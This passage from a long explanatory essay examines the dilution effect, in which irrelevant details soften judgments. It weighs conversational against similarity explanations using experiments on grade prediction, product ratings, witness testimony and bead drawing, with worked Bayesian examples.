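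Comparing the groups whose instructions affirmed relevance with those whose instructions left it open also tests whether people presume relevance by default. If they do, an experimenter who vouches for the information is telling them what they already believe, and dilution should be about the same in both groups. If vouching increases dilution a lot, people must have had some doubts to begin with. Standard dilution experiments, in which the experimenter usually doesn't vouch for the information, would then depend less on the presumption of relevance than the conversational account suggests.

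Any experiment of this kind also needs people who see only the diagnostic information under each set of instructions, because an instruction that casts doubt on the tennis may also cast doubt on the study hours. Suppose that when people presume relevance, their predictions have an extremity of 0.6 with study hours alone and 0.3 with the details added, and that when the instructions remove this presumption, the figures are 0.4 and 0.3. Dilution drops from 0.3 to 0.1, as the conversational account predicts, but only because people who saw the study hours alone trusted them less. People who also saw the details made equally extreme predictions under both sets of instructions.

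The way an experimenter suspends the presumption of relevance also matters. Telling people that a computer chose the items at random gives them reason to think some are useless, but leaves them to decide which. Igou and Bless later used a warning in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*. Because a warning comes from the experimenter, cooperative listeners will look for its point too, and may take it as a hint to ignore something. If dilution then disappears, they could be following a different conversational cue.

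### Why using a detail should make a prediction milder

None of the results in the table would show why people who use a detail end up closer to the middle. The presumption of relevance gives them a reason to use the fact that a student keeps plants, but no reason to treat it as a bad sign in a student who works hard and a good sign in one who doesn't. As the engineer task shows, people who take a communicator seriously can instead become more confident.

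The conversational account therefore needs a further step. Different people may read the detail in opposite ways, or doubt about its meaning may make each person more cautious. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose as before that the odds of above-average grades start at 1 to 1 and that 31 hours of study a week has a likelihood ratio of 4. Someone who knows only the study hours should put the probability at 80%, which is 30 percentage points above the midpoint of 50%.

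Now suppose that everyone learns about the plants. Half of the participants decide that they show conscientiousness and multiply the odds by some number. The other half decide that they waste his time and divide the odds by the same number. The averages come out as follows:

| Strength of each reading | Plants as a good sign | Plants as a bad sign | Average | Extremity lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
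| 2 | 89% | 67% | 78% | 7% |
| 4 | 94% | 50% | 72% | 26% |
| 7 | 97% | 36% | 66% | 45% |

Opposite readings do lower the average, because a probability of 80% has more room to fall than to rise, but the effect is small unless people read a great deal into the plants. The average would lose 45% of its extremity, about what unaccountable participants lost in the 1989 grade task, only if people treated plants as stronger evidence than study time (a likelihood ratio of 7 against 4). Few people would do that with a detail they call worthless when asked about it separately. Disagreement on this scale should also be easy to see in the data, with one cluster of answers near 97% and another near 36%.

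Doubt looks more promising, and Madsen and colleagues had this in mind when they suggested that a possibly relevant item adds noise, but its effect depends on what the person is in doubt about. Suppose a participant has no idea whether keeping plants is a good or a bad sign. She thinks it as likely that 40% of good students and 20% of the rest keep plants as that the figures are reversed. Averaging the two possibilities, she should expect 30% of each group to keep plants. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, so her estimate should stay at 80%. A detail whose meaning is completely unclear should therefore have no effect, just like a detail with no meaning.

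So for doubt to dilute a sensible person's prediction, it has to spread to the study hours. She might wonder whether she has misunderstood the case, and whether 31 hours of study says as much about this student as she thought. Let *w* be the probability she gives to the possibility that his study time reveals nothing about his grades. If it is informative, the answer is 80%, and if it isn't, the answer is 50%. As long as 31 hours of study would be equally unsurprising either way, her estimate is a weighted average:

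estimate = (1 − w) × 80% + w × 50%

With *w* at 0.5, the estimate is 65%, which is half as extreme. The same calculation for a student who studies 3 hours gives 35% instead of 20%. This explains why predictions move toward the middle from both sides, as dilution experiments find. It also predicts that individual answers will cluster around 65% rather than split into two groups, so their spread could show which explanation is right.

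Grice's maxim of quantity suggests why a remark about plants could make someone doubt study time as a predictor of grades. If study time were enough to predict grades, a cooperative experimenter could have stopped after giving it. Since the experimenter went on, a listener might conclude that it was not enough. On this reading, the content of the added detail hardly matters, because the presence of any further information implies that the first fact does not settle the question.

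By this reasoning, if extra details give people a reason to doubt, people who see only the study hours have a reason to be more confident. Suppose someone who knows the study hours, but not yet whether more information will follow, puts the probability at 80% and expects extra details half of the time. If details would lower her estimate to 65%, their absence has to raise it to 95%, because the two estimates must average 80%. The people who read one fact are therefore not a neutral comparison group, and some of the measured dilution could be extra confidence among those who took the experimenter to mean that study time was all they needed.

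### Whether dilution is an error

These calculations bear on whether people who dilute are making a mistake. Schwarz defends them by arguing that researchers are the ones who break the rules of conversation. In an experiment, researchers may violate every one of Grice's maxims and may have designed the situation to hide this. In ordinary life, participants' efforts to find meaning would usually succeed, because there would usually be some meaning to find.

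Schwarz and colleagues connect this with a distinction that the psychologist David Funder drew in 1987 between errors, which are laboratory judgments that depart from a formal standard such as Bayes' rule, and mistakes, which are wrong judgments about the real world. An error is evidence of a mistake only if the thinking behind it also leads to wrong judgments in real life. A person who assumes that what speakers say is relevant will commit errors in a dilution experiment, but may make few mistakes in everyday conversation, where that assumption usually holds. On this basis, Schwarz claims that experiments lead psychologists to overestimate how common such errors are. He agrees with other psychologists that robust biases are likely to have many causes, not only conversational ones.

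Kahneman and Tversky accepted part of this criticism. In 1982 they wrote that participants are "likely to seek relevance in any experimental message", and that judgment researchers, themselves included, had given too little attention to conversation.

The defense works best when a speaker picks out information for a listener who has a particular question. Much information reaches people in other ways. A personnel file contains whatever accumulated in it, and a witness may ramble. Schwarz points out that people who chat to entertain each other don't expect every remark to serve a purpose. Someone who presumes that everything from these sources is relevant will make mistakes. How many depends on how much irrelevant material the sources contain and on whether people can switch the presumption off. An experiment that suspends the presumption can help show whether they can. If irrelevant details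 still dilute people's judgments after they learn that nobody vouched for those details, the same probably happens outside the laboratory.

The defense also covers only the first of the two steps. It can be reasonable to think that the experimenter mentioned the plants for a reason, but that alone doesn't justify moving the prediction toward the average. A participant who thinks "I don't know what the plants mean, so I'm less sure about his grades" is making an error even if the experimenter is fully cooperative, because a detail that could point either way should leave the estimate where it was. To justify a milder prediction, the participant has to believe that the extra information casts doubt on the study hours.

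The size of the effect can also make it hard to defend. The weighted average applies to grades as well as probabilities. In the 1989 study, irrelevant details made accountable people's grade predictions 82% less extreme. Doubt alone would justify this only if they were 82% sure that the difference between 3 and 31 hours of study a week meant nothing for this student, because they were told that he plays tennis and is cheerful. Some caution is reasonable when an experimenter adds unexplained details, but this much seems excessive.

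### What participants thought the experimenter meant

Whether a particular person made an error depends on what that person believed, which an average prediction doesn't reveal. In *Gricean Charity* (2006), the philosopher Carole Lee argues that psychologists should collect direct evidence about those beliefs. She approves of interpreting participants in light of conversational norms, which she calls Gricean charity. But she thinks researchers who do this must find out when communication in a given experiment succeeds or fails, and which norms the participants are following. Grice's maxims are working hypotheses about those norms and may be wrong in a particular case.

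Lee's main example is the Linda problem, another of Kahneman and Tversky's tasks. Participants read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared about social justice, and then rank eight statements about her by probability. Most rank "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". This ranking cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Lee points out that participants can compare the two statements without knowing anything about Linda's personality. Participants who assume the description is there for a reason may decide that "probable" must mean something like "plausible", since that would make the description useful.

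Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave participants a list of possible meanings for "probability" in the Linda problem, and only 12% of the meanings participants ticked were mathematical. Because people might take the shorter statement to mean that Linda is not a feminist, Tversky and Kahneman had tried adding that she works at the bank "whether or not" she is one. Dulany and Hilton found that only 28% of people understood this as intended. Apparently, even a careful clarification can fail, which is a reason to be wary of assuming that an instruction about relevance worked as the researcher intended.

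One objection to Gricean charity is that it can excuse any answer, because one can always find a reading of the task that makes the answer sensible. Lee replies that evidence about how people interpret a task can count against them as well as for them. When Dulany and Hilton asked participants to explain in their own words what "Linda is a bank teller" meant to them, many indicated that it didn't matter. Since both statements said she was a bank teller, they ignored that part and considered only whether she was a feminist. That is a bad mistake about probability, even if "probable" means "plausible".

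Lee also warns against assuming that all participants trust the experimenter. Students who know something about psychology may expect the stated purpose of a study to be false. They could reasonably stop presuming that the information they are given is relevant and try to work out the real purpose. Reassurances can also raise suspicion. Lee cites research by Singer, Hippler and Schwarz in which stronger promises of confidentiality made people less willing to answer a survey, apparently because they took the promises as a sign of embarrassing questions to come. Unaccountable participants in the 1989 dilution experiment received a strong promise of this sort, and we don't know how they interpreted it.

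Lee develops her argument through the Linda problem, but it can also be applied to research on dilution. Changing the instructions, as Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger did, provides indirect evidence, because the researcher still has to infer what people believed from how their predictions changed. Asking participants afterward why they thought the description mentioned tennis, and whether it changed how they saw the study hours, would be more direct. If the tennis detail weakened predictions as much among people who saw no reason for it as among those who thought it was a clue, the presumption of relevance could hardly be the cause. The conversational account would have much better support than it gets from averages if dilution occurred only among those who thought the detail was a clue.

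Their explanations would also help separate reasonable caution from error. Someone might say that the extra details made the student seem unusual, so study time might not mean much. That is at least a coherent reason for a milder prediction. Someone else might say that only one fact out of five pointed to high grades, so a grade near the average seemed fair. This person has counted four useless facts as evidence for an average grade, which is an error even if they assumed the experimenter was acting in good faith.

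Researchers would have to treat such answers with caution. Lee notes that psychologists generally doubt people's insight into what influences their judgments, a view that goes back to a 1977 paper by Nisbett and Wilson. A participant who didn't know why her prediction moved toward the average could easily invent a reason when asked. The explanations would be most convincing if researchers also changed the instructions. People who say they used the detail about tennis because the experimenter mentioned it should stop using it when they learn that a computer picked it at random.

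## The product-rating experiment and the dispute over it

Experimenters can weaken the presumption of relevance by attributing information to a computer, or simply by warning people that some of it might not be relevant to their task. The psychologists Eric Igou and Herbert Bless tested such a warning in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, using a product instead of a person. They first gave the warning to half of the participants. All participants then read positive or negative information about the product, with or without irrelevant details, and judged it.

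Participants who received no warning behaved as in earlier experiments. They judged the product more favorably after positive than after negative information, and irrelevant details reduced this difference. Igou and Bless found no dilution among participants who had received the warning. They concluded that dilution results in part from the rules of everyday communication.

The wording may explain why this warning apparently worked when the one in the 1989 experiment did not. Tetlock and Boettger's warning left open the possibility that all of the information was useful. Igou and Bless told participants that *some* of it might be irrelevant, which gave them reason to expect a mixture and to consider each item separately. In the master's project *The Dilution Effect*, Manoel (2010) used a vaguer warning, like the 1989 one, telling 60 people that product information "may or may not be helpful".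 Concrete irrelevant details still diluted the judgments of those who knew little about the type of product. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and everyone received the same warning.

Fein and Hilton's voting experiment is harder to reconcile with the 2005 result. Its cover story, that passages had been picked at random, gave participants at least as much reason to expect useless material as Igou and Bless's warning did. Yet irrelevant details still weakened the influence of a candidate's party.

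### Kemmelmeier's reanalysis

Markus Kemmelmeier, a social psychologist at the University of Nevada, Reno, doubted that Igou and Bless had found the cause of dilution. He had already studied whether distinguishing useful from useless information eliminates the effect, in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2004). In *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* (2007), he reanalyzed Igou and Bless's data, ran his own experiment and combined the results of the available studies. He concluded that their data gave the conversational account weak support at best.

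It is easy to overrate a result in which an effect appears in one group and not in another. The conversational account depends on the difference between the groups, which takes three subtractions to calculate:

spread = average rating after positive information − average rating after negative information

dilution = spread without irrelevant details − spread with them

effect of the warning = dilution without the warning − dilution with the warning

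Suppose an experiment produced these (invented) results:

| | Spread without details | Spread with details | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Warning | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

Suppose also that each estimate of dilution has a standard error, the typical size of its chance error, of 0.36. Dilution is then 2.8 standard errors from zero without the warning, which is clearly significant, and 1.1 with it, which is not. These results are weak evidence that the warning worked, even though only one of them is significant. The warning's effect is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, and its standard error is √(0.36² + 0.36²), or about 0.51. The effect is therefore only 1.2 standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time.

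An experiment can thus find dilution in one group and not in the other without giving good evidence that the groups differ. Igou and Bless would have needed a large sample or a very large effect to make a convincing case from one experiment.

### The new experiment and the meta-analysis

Kemmelmeier's own experiment had 224 participants and produced no evidence for the conversational account. That result counts against the account, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. If the participants were divided evenly among the eight combinations of positive or negative information, details or no details, and warning or no warning, the estimate of how far the warning reduced dilution would have a margin of error of about half a standard deviation in either direction. Such an experiment would almost certainly detect the elimination of dilution as large as the 1.1 standard deviations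 in the 1989 grade task. If dilution were a more ordinary 0.4 standard deviations, the experiment would fail to detect its complete elimination about two times in three.

A meta-analysis pools the results of separate experiments, which can help when individual samples are too small. Kemmelmeier concluded from his meta-analysis that dilution occurs whether or not conversational norms are at work. Pooling makes the average more precise, but the experiments may still differ in ways that affect the comparison. Studies that lead participants to doubt the details' relevance may also use different materials from studies that don't, and Peters and Rothbart's work suggests that the choice of details can determine whether dilution occurs. The most informative comparisons come from experiments that varied the presumption of relevance while keeping the details the same, and researchers had run few of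 those by 2007.

### Need for structure

In Kemmelmeier's experiment, irrelevant details diluted the judgments only of participants with a high personal need for structure, which is a desire to keep one's life and one's view of other people simple and orderly. Psychologists measure it with an 11-item questionnaire that Neuberg and Newsom published in 1993. Four items cover the desire for structure itself, and seven cover reactions to situations that lack it.

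In *The closed-mindedness that wasn't*, Kemmelmeier (2015) describes how a need for structure affects judgments of other people. Someone who dislikes ambiguity can reduce it by sorting people into categories. People with a high need for structure rely more on stereotypes and are quicker to infer a trait from behavior. If they hear that someone won a chess tournament and graduated with high honors, they readily categorize that person as intelligent. They then expect other things that fit the category, such as an impressive school record.

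This is why Kemmelmeier thinks his finding favors a perceptual explanation of dilution. On the similarity account, people who habitually think in categories should be most affected by details that spoil the match with a typical case. Someone who considers each fact separately can dismiss the detail about the plants as uninformative and rely on the study hours. The conversational account does not obviously explain this difference, because people with a low need for structure also know that speakers usually try to be relevant.

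But conversational norms could also explain this, since people who dislike ambiguity may be especially bothered by an apparently pointless remark and try harder to work out why the experimenter made it. This would fit *Judgments and decisions based on attempts to disambiguate the given information*, in which Igou uses conversational rules to explain dilution and the effects of wording and order. A warning could help separate the two explanations. If it reduced dilution among people with a high need for structure, they were probably responding to what they thought the experimenter meant. If it made no difference, resemblance would be the more likely cause.

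Kemmelmeier's 2015 experiments show one way this trait can make judgments milder, though they did not concern dilution. In one, 102 students read about 24 actions by a man called Bob. Half suggested that he was intelligent, a quarter suggested that he was not, and a quarter were neutral. For other students, the proportions of intelligent and unintelligent actions were reversed. The unintelligent actions included failing an aptitude test and leaving the windows open while running the air conditioner.

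Students with a low desire for structure rated the mostly intelligent Bob at 5.03 on a seven-point scale and the mostly unintelligent Bob at 3.95, a gap of 1.08. Those with a high desire for structure gave ratings of 5.02 and 4.69, a gap of 0.33. The evidence for a difference between the two groups was borderline (p = 0.053), but an experiment with 80 other students found a similar pattern.

The milder ratings seem to have come from attention to contradictory evidence. Students with a high desire for structure recalled 51% of the actions that conflicted with the overall impression of Bob, while those with a low desire recalled 41%. Both groups recalled almost the same share of neutral actions (31% and 32%). Kemmelmeier explains that once people have categorized someone, whatever doesn't fit will "stick out" and they will try to reconcile it with the rest.

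It isn't clear that this also explains dilution. Failing an aptitude test conflicts with being intelligent, but keeping plants is just not part of how people picture a star student. The same process would cause dilution only if people with a high need for structure reacted to merely unexpected details much as they react to contradictory ones. Every student in the Bob experiment read neutral actions, so the ratings can't show whether those actions made a difference.

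Need for structure also can't easily account for the 1989 results. If only half of the unaccountable participants had a high need for structure, and only they diluted, their grade predictions would have had to become about 90% less extreme to produce the average loss of 45%. About four-fifths of the accountable participants would have had to dilute to produce their average loss of 82%, even if everyone who diluted had predicted an exactly average grade. It is unlikely that so many had an unusually strong need for structure. Unless the 1989 averages are inflated, accountability must have diluted the judgments of many people who lacked the trait.

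### Dilution where nobody is cooperating

Kemmelmeier also gave what he called a "very mundane" reason for doubting the conversational account, in a passage that Madsen and colleagues quote. He argued that dilution is as common outside the laboratory as inside it. In many cases outside the laboratory, "there are no specific individuals who can be identified as the source" of the irrelevant information. In others, such as an accounting audit, the person supplying the information may be trying to deceive. If people dilute their judgments when nobody is cooperating with them, a belief in the speaker's cooperation can't be the cause.

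One possible reply is that people presume relevance out of habit. They spend much of their lives in conversations where the presumption works, and may apply it to files and financial records without asking who put the material there or why. In a 2011 exchange with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, Igou argued that conversational inferences must be largely unconscious and automatic because people make them so often.

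Igou's evidence came from an experiment he had published with Bless in 2003, in which participants read one argument for a position and one against it. The later argument had more influence, but only when the same communicator presented both. Igou thought it unlikely that participants had consciously considered why there was one communicator or two. If he is right, people can respond to a conversational cue without deliberating, which makes it more plausible that they sometimes respond to misleading cues.

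But explaining dilution by habit makes the conversational account harder to test. If people presume relevance even when there is no speaker, dilution without a speaker no longer counts against the account. Its supporters would have to say when the habit should stop, and Igou and Bless's warning suggests one condition. The supporters would then have to explain why an audit, where people have good reason to be suspicious, doesn't have the same effect as a one-sentence warning.

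Suspicion might also produce milder judgments for a different reason. An auditor who thinks a client is hiding something may wonder whether the irrelevant material is meant to distract from a problem, and so trust the useful evidence less. Dilution could therefore have different causes in an audit and in a grade prediction. Kemmelmeier's argument works well against the claim that all dilution comes from trusting a cooperative speaker, but it doesn't rule out such trust as a cause in experiments, where participants usually have a speaker to trust.

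### Igou's answer and the rejoinder

Igou (2007), in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect*, defended the product experiment and argued that Kemmelmeier's alternative had limitations of its own. Igou called the alternative motivational because people want to satisfy a need for structure, whereas Kemmelmeier had called it social-perceptual because it concerns how people see others. The two descriptions are compatible, since the motive leads people to use categories, which then shape what they see.

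Kemmelmeier replied in *Is Diagnostic Evidence on the Dilution Effect Weakened When Nondiagnostic Objections Are Added?* (2007). The title likens Igou's objections to the irrelevant details in a dilution experiment, which should not change a judgment. Kemmelmeier rejected the objections as without merit, but he conceded that Igou had pointed to an unanswered question about processing motivation, or how much effort people are willing to put into a judgment.

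This is a substantial concession, because effort could either reduce or increase dilution. People who try harder may notice that the plants are useless and ignore them, or they may think more about the details and dilute more, as the accountable participants did in 1989. A warning that some information is irrelevant may itself make people read more carefully. If so, closer reading could explain why dilution disappeared in the product experiment, and the presumption of relevance might have little to do with it.

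Effort also complicates the need-for-structure finding. People with a high need for structure generally want to save effort, which is why categories appeal to them. But Kemmelmeier later pointed out that facts that don't fit a category can lead them to do considerable mental work, so it is hard to predict whether they would dilute because they think too little about irrelevant details or too much.

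Researchers could study this by measuring how long people spend on each item. Kemmelmeier did so in the last of his 2015 experiments, in which students pressed a key to move from one of Bob's actions to the next. They spent an average of 4.85 seconds on neutral actions and a little over 5 seconds on those related to his intelligence. The same method could show whether a warning in a dilution experiment makes people skip the useless items or read everything more closely.

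Except on the question of effort, the two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Igou and Bless claimed only that conversational rules partly cause dilution, which is compatible with some dilution remaining when those rules don't apply. To refute their claim, Kemmelmeier would need to show that the amount of dilution stays about the same when the rules don't apply, which takes far more data. He accepted that conversational norms can be involved in eliminating dilution and denied only that they produce it. These views are consistent, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin.

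This leaves open why a warning would remove an effect that conversation didn't cause. Mercier suggested an answer in his exchange with Igou. He doubted that people understand a description differently when they learn that some of it was chosen at random, since they still have to understand all of it in case some of it is useful. He thought people take irrelevant information into account because they find it hard to justify ignoring it, and that a disclaimer gives them a good reason to ignore it.

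Mercier offered this explanation as a comment, without an experiment to support it, but it fits the 1989 results well. Participants who expected an interview had the greatest need for a justification, and they diluted the most. The explanation also suggests that a clear warning should help accountable people more than others, because they would have an answer ready if the interviewer asked why they had ignored the detail about tennis.

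### Conversational skill and errors of judgment

If people make errors because they follow the rules of conversation, the most skilled conversationalists might be the most easily misled by an experimenter who breaks those rules. Slugoski and Wilson (1998) examined this possibility in *Contribution of Conversation Skills to the Production of Judgmental Errors*, using six tasks that covered the dilution effect, the neglect of base rates, the error in the Linda problem, the primacy effect, confirmation bias (favoring evidence for what one already believes), and the tendency to underuse information about how most people behave.

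To measure conversational skill, they used a method that the psychologist David Clarke developed in 1975, in which people put the shuffled lines of a dialogue back in order. They used the results to measure how much participants sought relevance and how responsive participants were. They called the combination of these two measures "Pragmatic Competence" and found that it predicted performance on two separate subsets of the six tasks. They concluded that biased social judgments are at least partly due to what participants expect from a cooperative experimenter, although they noted that some of these expectations are unreasonable.

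This is better evidence about these errors in general than about dilution in particular. Performance on the tasks was not all correlated, so conversational skill may matter for some errors and not others. Skill at reconstructing a dialogue is probably also correlated with verbal ability and carefulness, either of which could affect judgments for other reasons. Experiments that change the instructions avoid this problem because they compare groups that differ only in what they were told.

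Kemmelmeier's finding about need for structure has the same weakness as Slugoski and Wilson's finding about conversational skill, because neither study could assign people the trait it measured. Measuring both traits in the same people would be more informative than either study alone. If need for structure predicted dilution among people of equal conversational skill, and skill made no difference among people with an equal need for structure, Kemmelmeier's explanation would look considerably stronger.

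### Dilution in moral judgments

Igou later studied dilution in moral judgments with Cillian McHugh. *The Moral Dilution Effect* (McHugh and Igou, 2025) reports four studies, with a total of 2,535 participants, in which people evaluated the character of morally good and morally bad individuals. Adding irrelevant information made the bad individuals seem less bad and the good ones less good. The effect was more robust for the bad individuals.

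McHugh and Igou derived their prediction from the similarity account, which fits recent theories that treat moral judgment as placing people in categories.

McHugh and Igou also considered whether irrelevant details make people seem more human. Someone might judge a wrongdoer less harshly after learning about an ordinary hobby or habit, because it is harder to condemn a person than a list of bad deeds. They found that this did not explain the effect. It would also be an odd explanation for the results with good people, who should benefit from seeming more human but received less favorable evaluations.

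Highhouse and colleagues failed to find dilution in grade predictions, but these results show that it can appear in large samples, at least for some judgments. The kind of judgment may matter because people evaluating someone's character are already deciding what kind of person they are, so resemblance to a typical good or bad person is close to what they are being asked to judge. People can estimate a grade average from study time without forming much of an impression of the student.

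## Dilution in witness testimony and in judgments of images

If dilution depends on trusting a cooperative speaker, it should weaken when the irrelevant details come from someone who may well ramble, and disappear when nobody is speaking. Kemmelmeier had pointed to audits and other real settings where this does not seem to happen. Madsen and colleagues tested the idea with a criminal case in which witnesses, rather than the experimenter, supplied the irrelevant details.

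The case was a simplified version of a real one from Paris. A homeless man, Tommy, had died after a fall, and an anonymous informant told the police that someone had punched him. Participants read the summary as if they were on the jury and rated, from 0 to 100%, how likely it was that the defendant, Siem, had assaulted Tommy. They then read more evidence and gave a second rating. The useful evidence was that the two men had quarreled over drugs and that Siem had threatened Tommy several times. The irrelevant evidence was that Siem took long strides and liked funny, brightly colored clothes.

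Half of the participants read only the useful part, and half read both. For some people in each half, the evidence had no named source and was just "information added to the initial enquiry". For the others, the useful part came from Mrs. Lanavan, a social worker whom everyone considered trustworthy, and the irrelevant part from Ms. Harry, a drug addict with a serious personality disorder. The researchers excluded 15 people who finished in under two minutes, which left 185. Their average ratings were:

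| Evidence | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No named source, useful only | 60.7 | 69.9 | +9.3 |
| No named source, irrelevant details added | 64.4 | 69.2 | +4.8 |
| Witnesses, useful only | 59.0 | 66.3 | +7.4 |
| Witnesses, irrelevant details added | 62.7 | 61.3 | −1.4 |

The details about Siem's walk and clothes reduced the effect of the evidence by an average of 6.6 points (p = 0.019). Madsen and colleagues took this as a replication of the dilution effect in a setting with little room for conversational influence, and suggested that such influence did not cause the original effect either.

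The result is less solid when the two kinds of source are analyzed separately. Without a named source, dilution was 4.4 points. The published tests imply a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 12, so a figure this large could easily have arisen without any real dilution. With witnesses, dilution was 8.7 points, which is significant by itself, but the irrelevant details always came from the unreliable witness. The experiment was too small to show whether 8.7 really differs from 4.4.

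The people who would later read the irrelevant details also happened to start about 3.7 points higher in both halves, before they had seen any testimony. Where there was no named source, the two groups finished almost level, at 69.9 and 69.2. People who happen to start low tend to rise more when asked again, so comparing changes probably exaggerates the dilution here. Average dilution, calculated from the published statistics and adjusted for the starting points, is about 5 points, which is only just significant.

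### A witness is also a speaker

Even when information is presented as a witness's testimony, the experimenter is still communicating with participants, because someone had to decide that the summary would mention Siem's clothes. The instructions also told participants that the story had been shortened significantly, so they knew the summary was selective. They could reasonably think that any detail kept after such heavy cutting must matter, which may have strengthened the presumption of relevance.

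The version without a named source has a similar problem. Investigators do not usually add notes to an inquiry at random, so a participant might assume that a police officer thought Siem's walk was worth recording. To weaken this assumption, the researchers could have told participants that a computer had drawn sentences at random from the court file, as Schwarz and colleagues did with their personality sketches.

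The details may also have been useful to a juror. The informant had described the attacker as a drug addict of Senegalese descent, in his fifties, who often hung around the square, but had not mentioned his clothes. If Siem was known for bright colors, a careful juror might wonder why the informant had left out the most noticeable thing about him, and become a little less sure that Siem was the attacker. Madsen and colleagues do not report asking other people whether the testimony was worthless, as Tetlock and Boettger did with their details about Robert, so some of the apparent dilution could have come from this kind of reasoning.

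### Reliable and unreliable witnesses

In a second experiment, Madsen and colleagues varied which witness gave which testimony. The 100 participants read the same case and estimated Siem's guilt themselves. They then read both pieces of testimony and estimated how convinced a jury would be, first by the useful testimony alone and then by the two together.

| Who gave the testimony | Own estimate before | Jury, useful only | Jury, both |
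|---|---|---|---|
| Useful from the social worker, irrelevant from the unstable witness | 57.4 | 71.6 | 63.8 |
| Useful from the unstable witness, irrelevant from the social worker | 64.2 | 56.1 | 58.6 |

The estimate fell by 7.8 points (p = 0.004) when the unstable witness described Siem's walk and clothes, but rose by 2.5 points, which could easily be chance, when the social worker described them. Madsen and colleagues concluded that irrelevant information has a strong dilution effect when it comes from an unreliable source but not when it comes from a reliable one.

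If they are right, this is a problem for the presumption of relevance. Listeners should look for a reason when a sensible social worker mentions a man's walk, but they can dismiss the same remark from someone with paranoid delusions. The conversational account would therefore predict more dilution from the social worker's remark. The similarity account predicts the same amount from both, because it holds that the details matter only as features of Siem.

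Under Bayes' rule, the witness's reliability should not matter either. If guilty and innocent men are equally likely to wear bright clothes, a truthful report of bright clothes has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so does a delusional one if the witness's delusions are unrelated to Siem's guilt. Yet the fall from 71.6% to 63.8% is a drop in the odds from about 2.5:1 to about 1.8:1. Participants therefore expected a jury to treat the unstable witness's remarks as evidence of innocence, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.7.

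But the experiment cannot show that the source of the irrelevant testimony made the difference, because the researchers swapped both sources at once. When the social worker gave the irrelevant testimony, the useful testimony came from the unstable witness, and participants did not expect a jury to believe it. Their estimate was already down to 56.1, close to the middle of the scale, so irrelevant testimony could hardly pull it any closer. A fairer test would have the social worker report the threats in every group and change only who described the clothes.

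Because the question was about a jury, participants may have been reporting how they thought other people react to bad witnesses, which may not match how they would react themselves. All participants also gave the two jury estimates side by side, and being asked about a case with and without a witness may have made them feel that the answers should differ.

Thirty participants left comments in the group where the unstable witness gave the irrelevant testimony. Eleven said that it would make no difference, and 13 said that it would. One of the 13 thought the unstable witness took away from the validity of the first. Another suggested that "maybe the prosecution loses some credibility" by calling someone with nothing substantial to say. Madsen and colleagues warn against relying on so few comments, but the writer of the second one was drawing an inference about the prosecution rather than treating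 the clothes as evidence about Siem. That inference depended on the assumption that a prosecutor with a strong case would not waste the court's time.

### When listeners expect the strongest evidence

This conversational inference differs from the presumption of relevance because it comes from considering what the speaker would have said if there had been something better to say. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, studied it with a game modeled on a courtroom. Five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, are hidden from a judge, who must decide whether their average length is more than 5 inches. Two contestants can see the sticks, and each may show the judge one. One contestant earns a reward if the judge decides the average is more than 5 inches, and the other if the judge decides it is less.

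Suppose the contestant who wants the judge to say "longer" shows a 6-inch stick. Taken at face value, this is weak evidence for "longer". If the other four sticks average 5 inches, the overall average is (6 + 4 × 5) / 5 = 5.2. But a contestant trying to win would show the longest stick available. The other four must be between 1 and 6 inches, or about 3.5 on average, so the overall average is (6 + 4 × 3.5) / 5 = 4, and the judge should conclude that the sticks are probably short.

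The researchers first asked 723 participants which stick they expected a contestant to show, then had them play the judge. About two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. After seeing a weak stick, this group put the chance that the contestant was right at 34.7 on average, where 50 is neutral, while the rest averaged 50.1. The weak stick therefore counted against the contestant only among participants who thought the contestant would have shown a stronger one if possible.

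Barnett and colleagues did not assign people to these expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they thought about the game. A short stick is also weak evidence rather than irrelevant. Still, their reasoning applies to the trial. A juror who has heard about the threats may expect equally damaging evidence next, such as testimony from someone who saw the punch. If the next witness talks about bright clothes, the juror learns that there is probably no eyewitness, which is a good reason to be less sure of Siem's guilt. A poorer witness makes the prosecution look more desperate, which might be why the unstable witness did more harm.

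So a lawyer's or witness's lack of neutrality changes the inference that listeners draw from the conversation, and the new inference also makes judgments milder. The dilution Madsen and colleagues observed in court is compatible with a conversational explanation, but their design doesn't show that it is correct.

### Drawing beads from a box

A better way to remove the speaker is to choose the evidence at random. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment that James Shanteau published in 1975. An experimenter drew beads from one of two boxes, putting each bead back before drawing the next. One box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and the other held the reverse. After every two beads, participants estimated the probability that the beads came from the mostly white box.

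In one sequence the first two beads were white. Each white bead has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, so if the boxes are equally likely at the start, two white beads make the odds about 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84%. The next two pairs each had one white and one red bead. Each pair has a likelihood ratio of (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 1, so the answer should have stayed at 84%. Participants' average estimates were 69.3% after two beads, 64.0% after four and 60.6% after six. The two uninformative pairs moved the average estimate 45% of the way back to 50%.

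Nobody chose those beads to tell participants something. An experimenter who asks for a new estimate after each pair may imply that the estimate should change, but that hint is much weaker than a description of a student written for predicting grades, and it does not suggest moving toward the middle. The beads are an imperfect match for irrelevant details, though, because a red bead is real evidence for the other box, and participants have to calculate to see that it exactly cancels a white one. People who are unsure how to combine conflicting evidence might become more cautious, yet have no tendency to treat a student's tennis as evidence against good grades.

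### Faces in two halves

Hotaling and colleagues tested whether dilution also occurs when people combine evidence by looking rather than by reasoning. They showed 19 students a test face between the faces of two family heads, Jones and Smith, and asked which of the two it resembled more. Each test face was a blend of the two. A face that was 90% Jones gave strong evidence for Jones, while one that was 60% Jones gave weak evidence.

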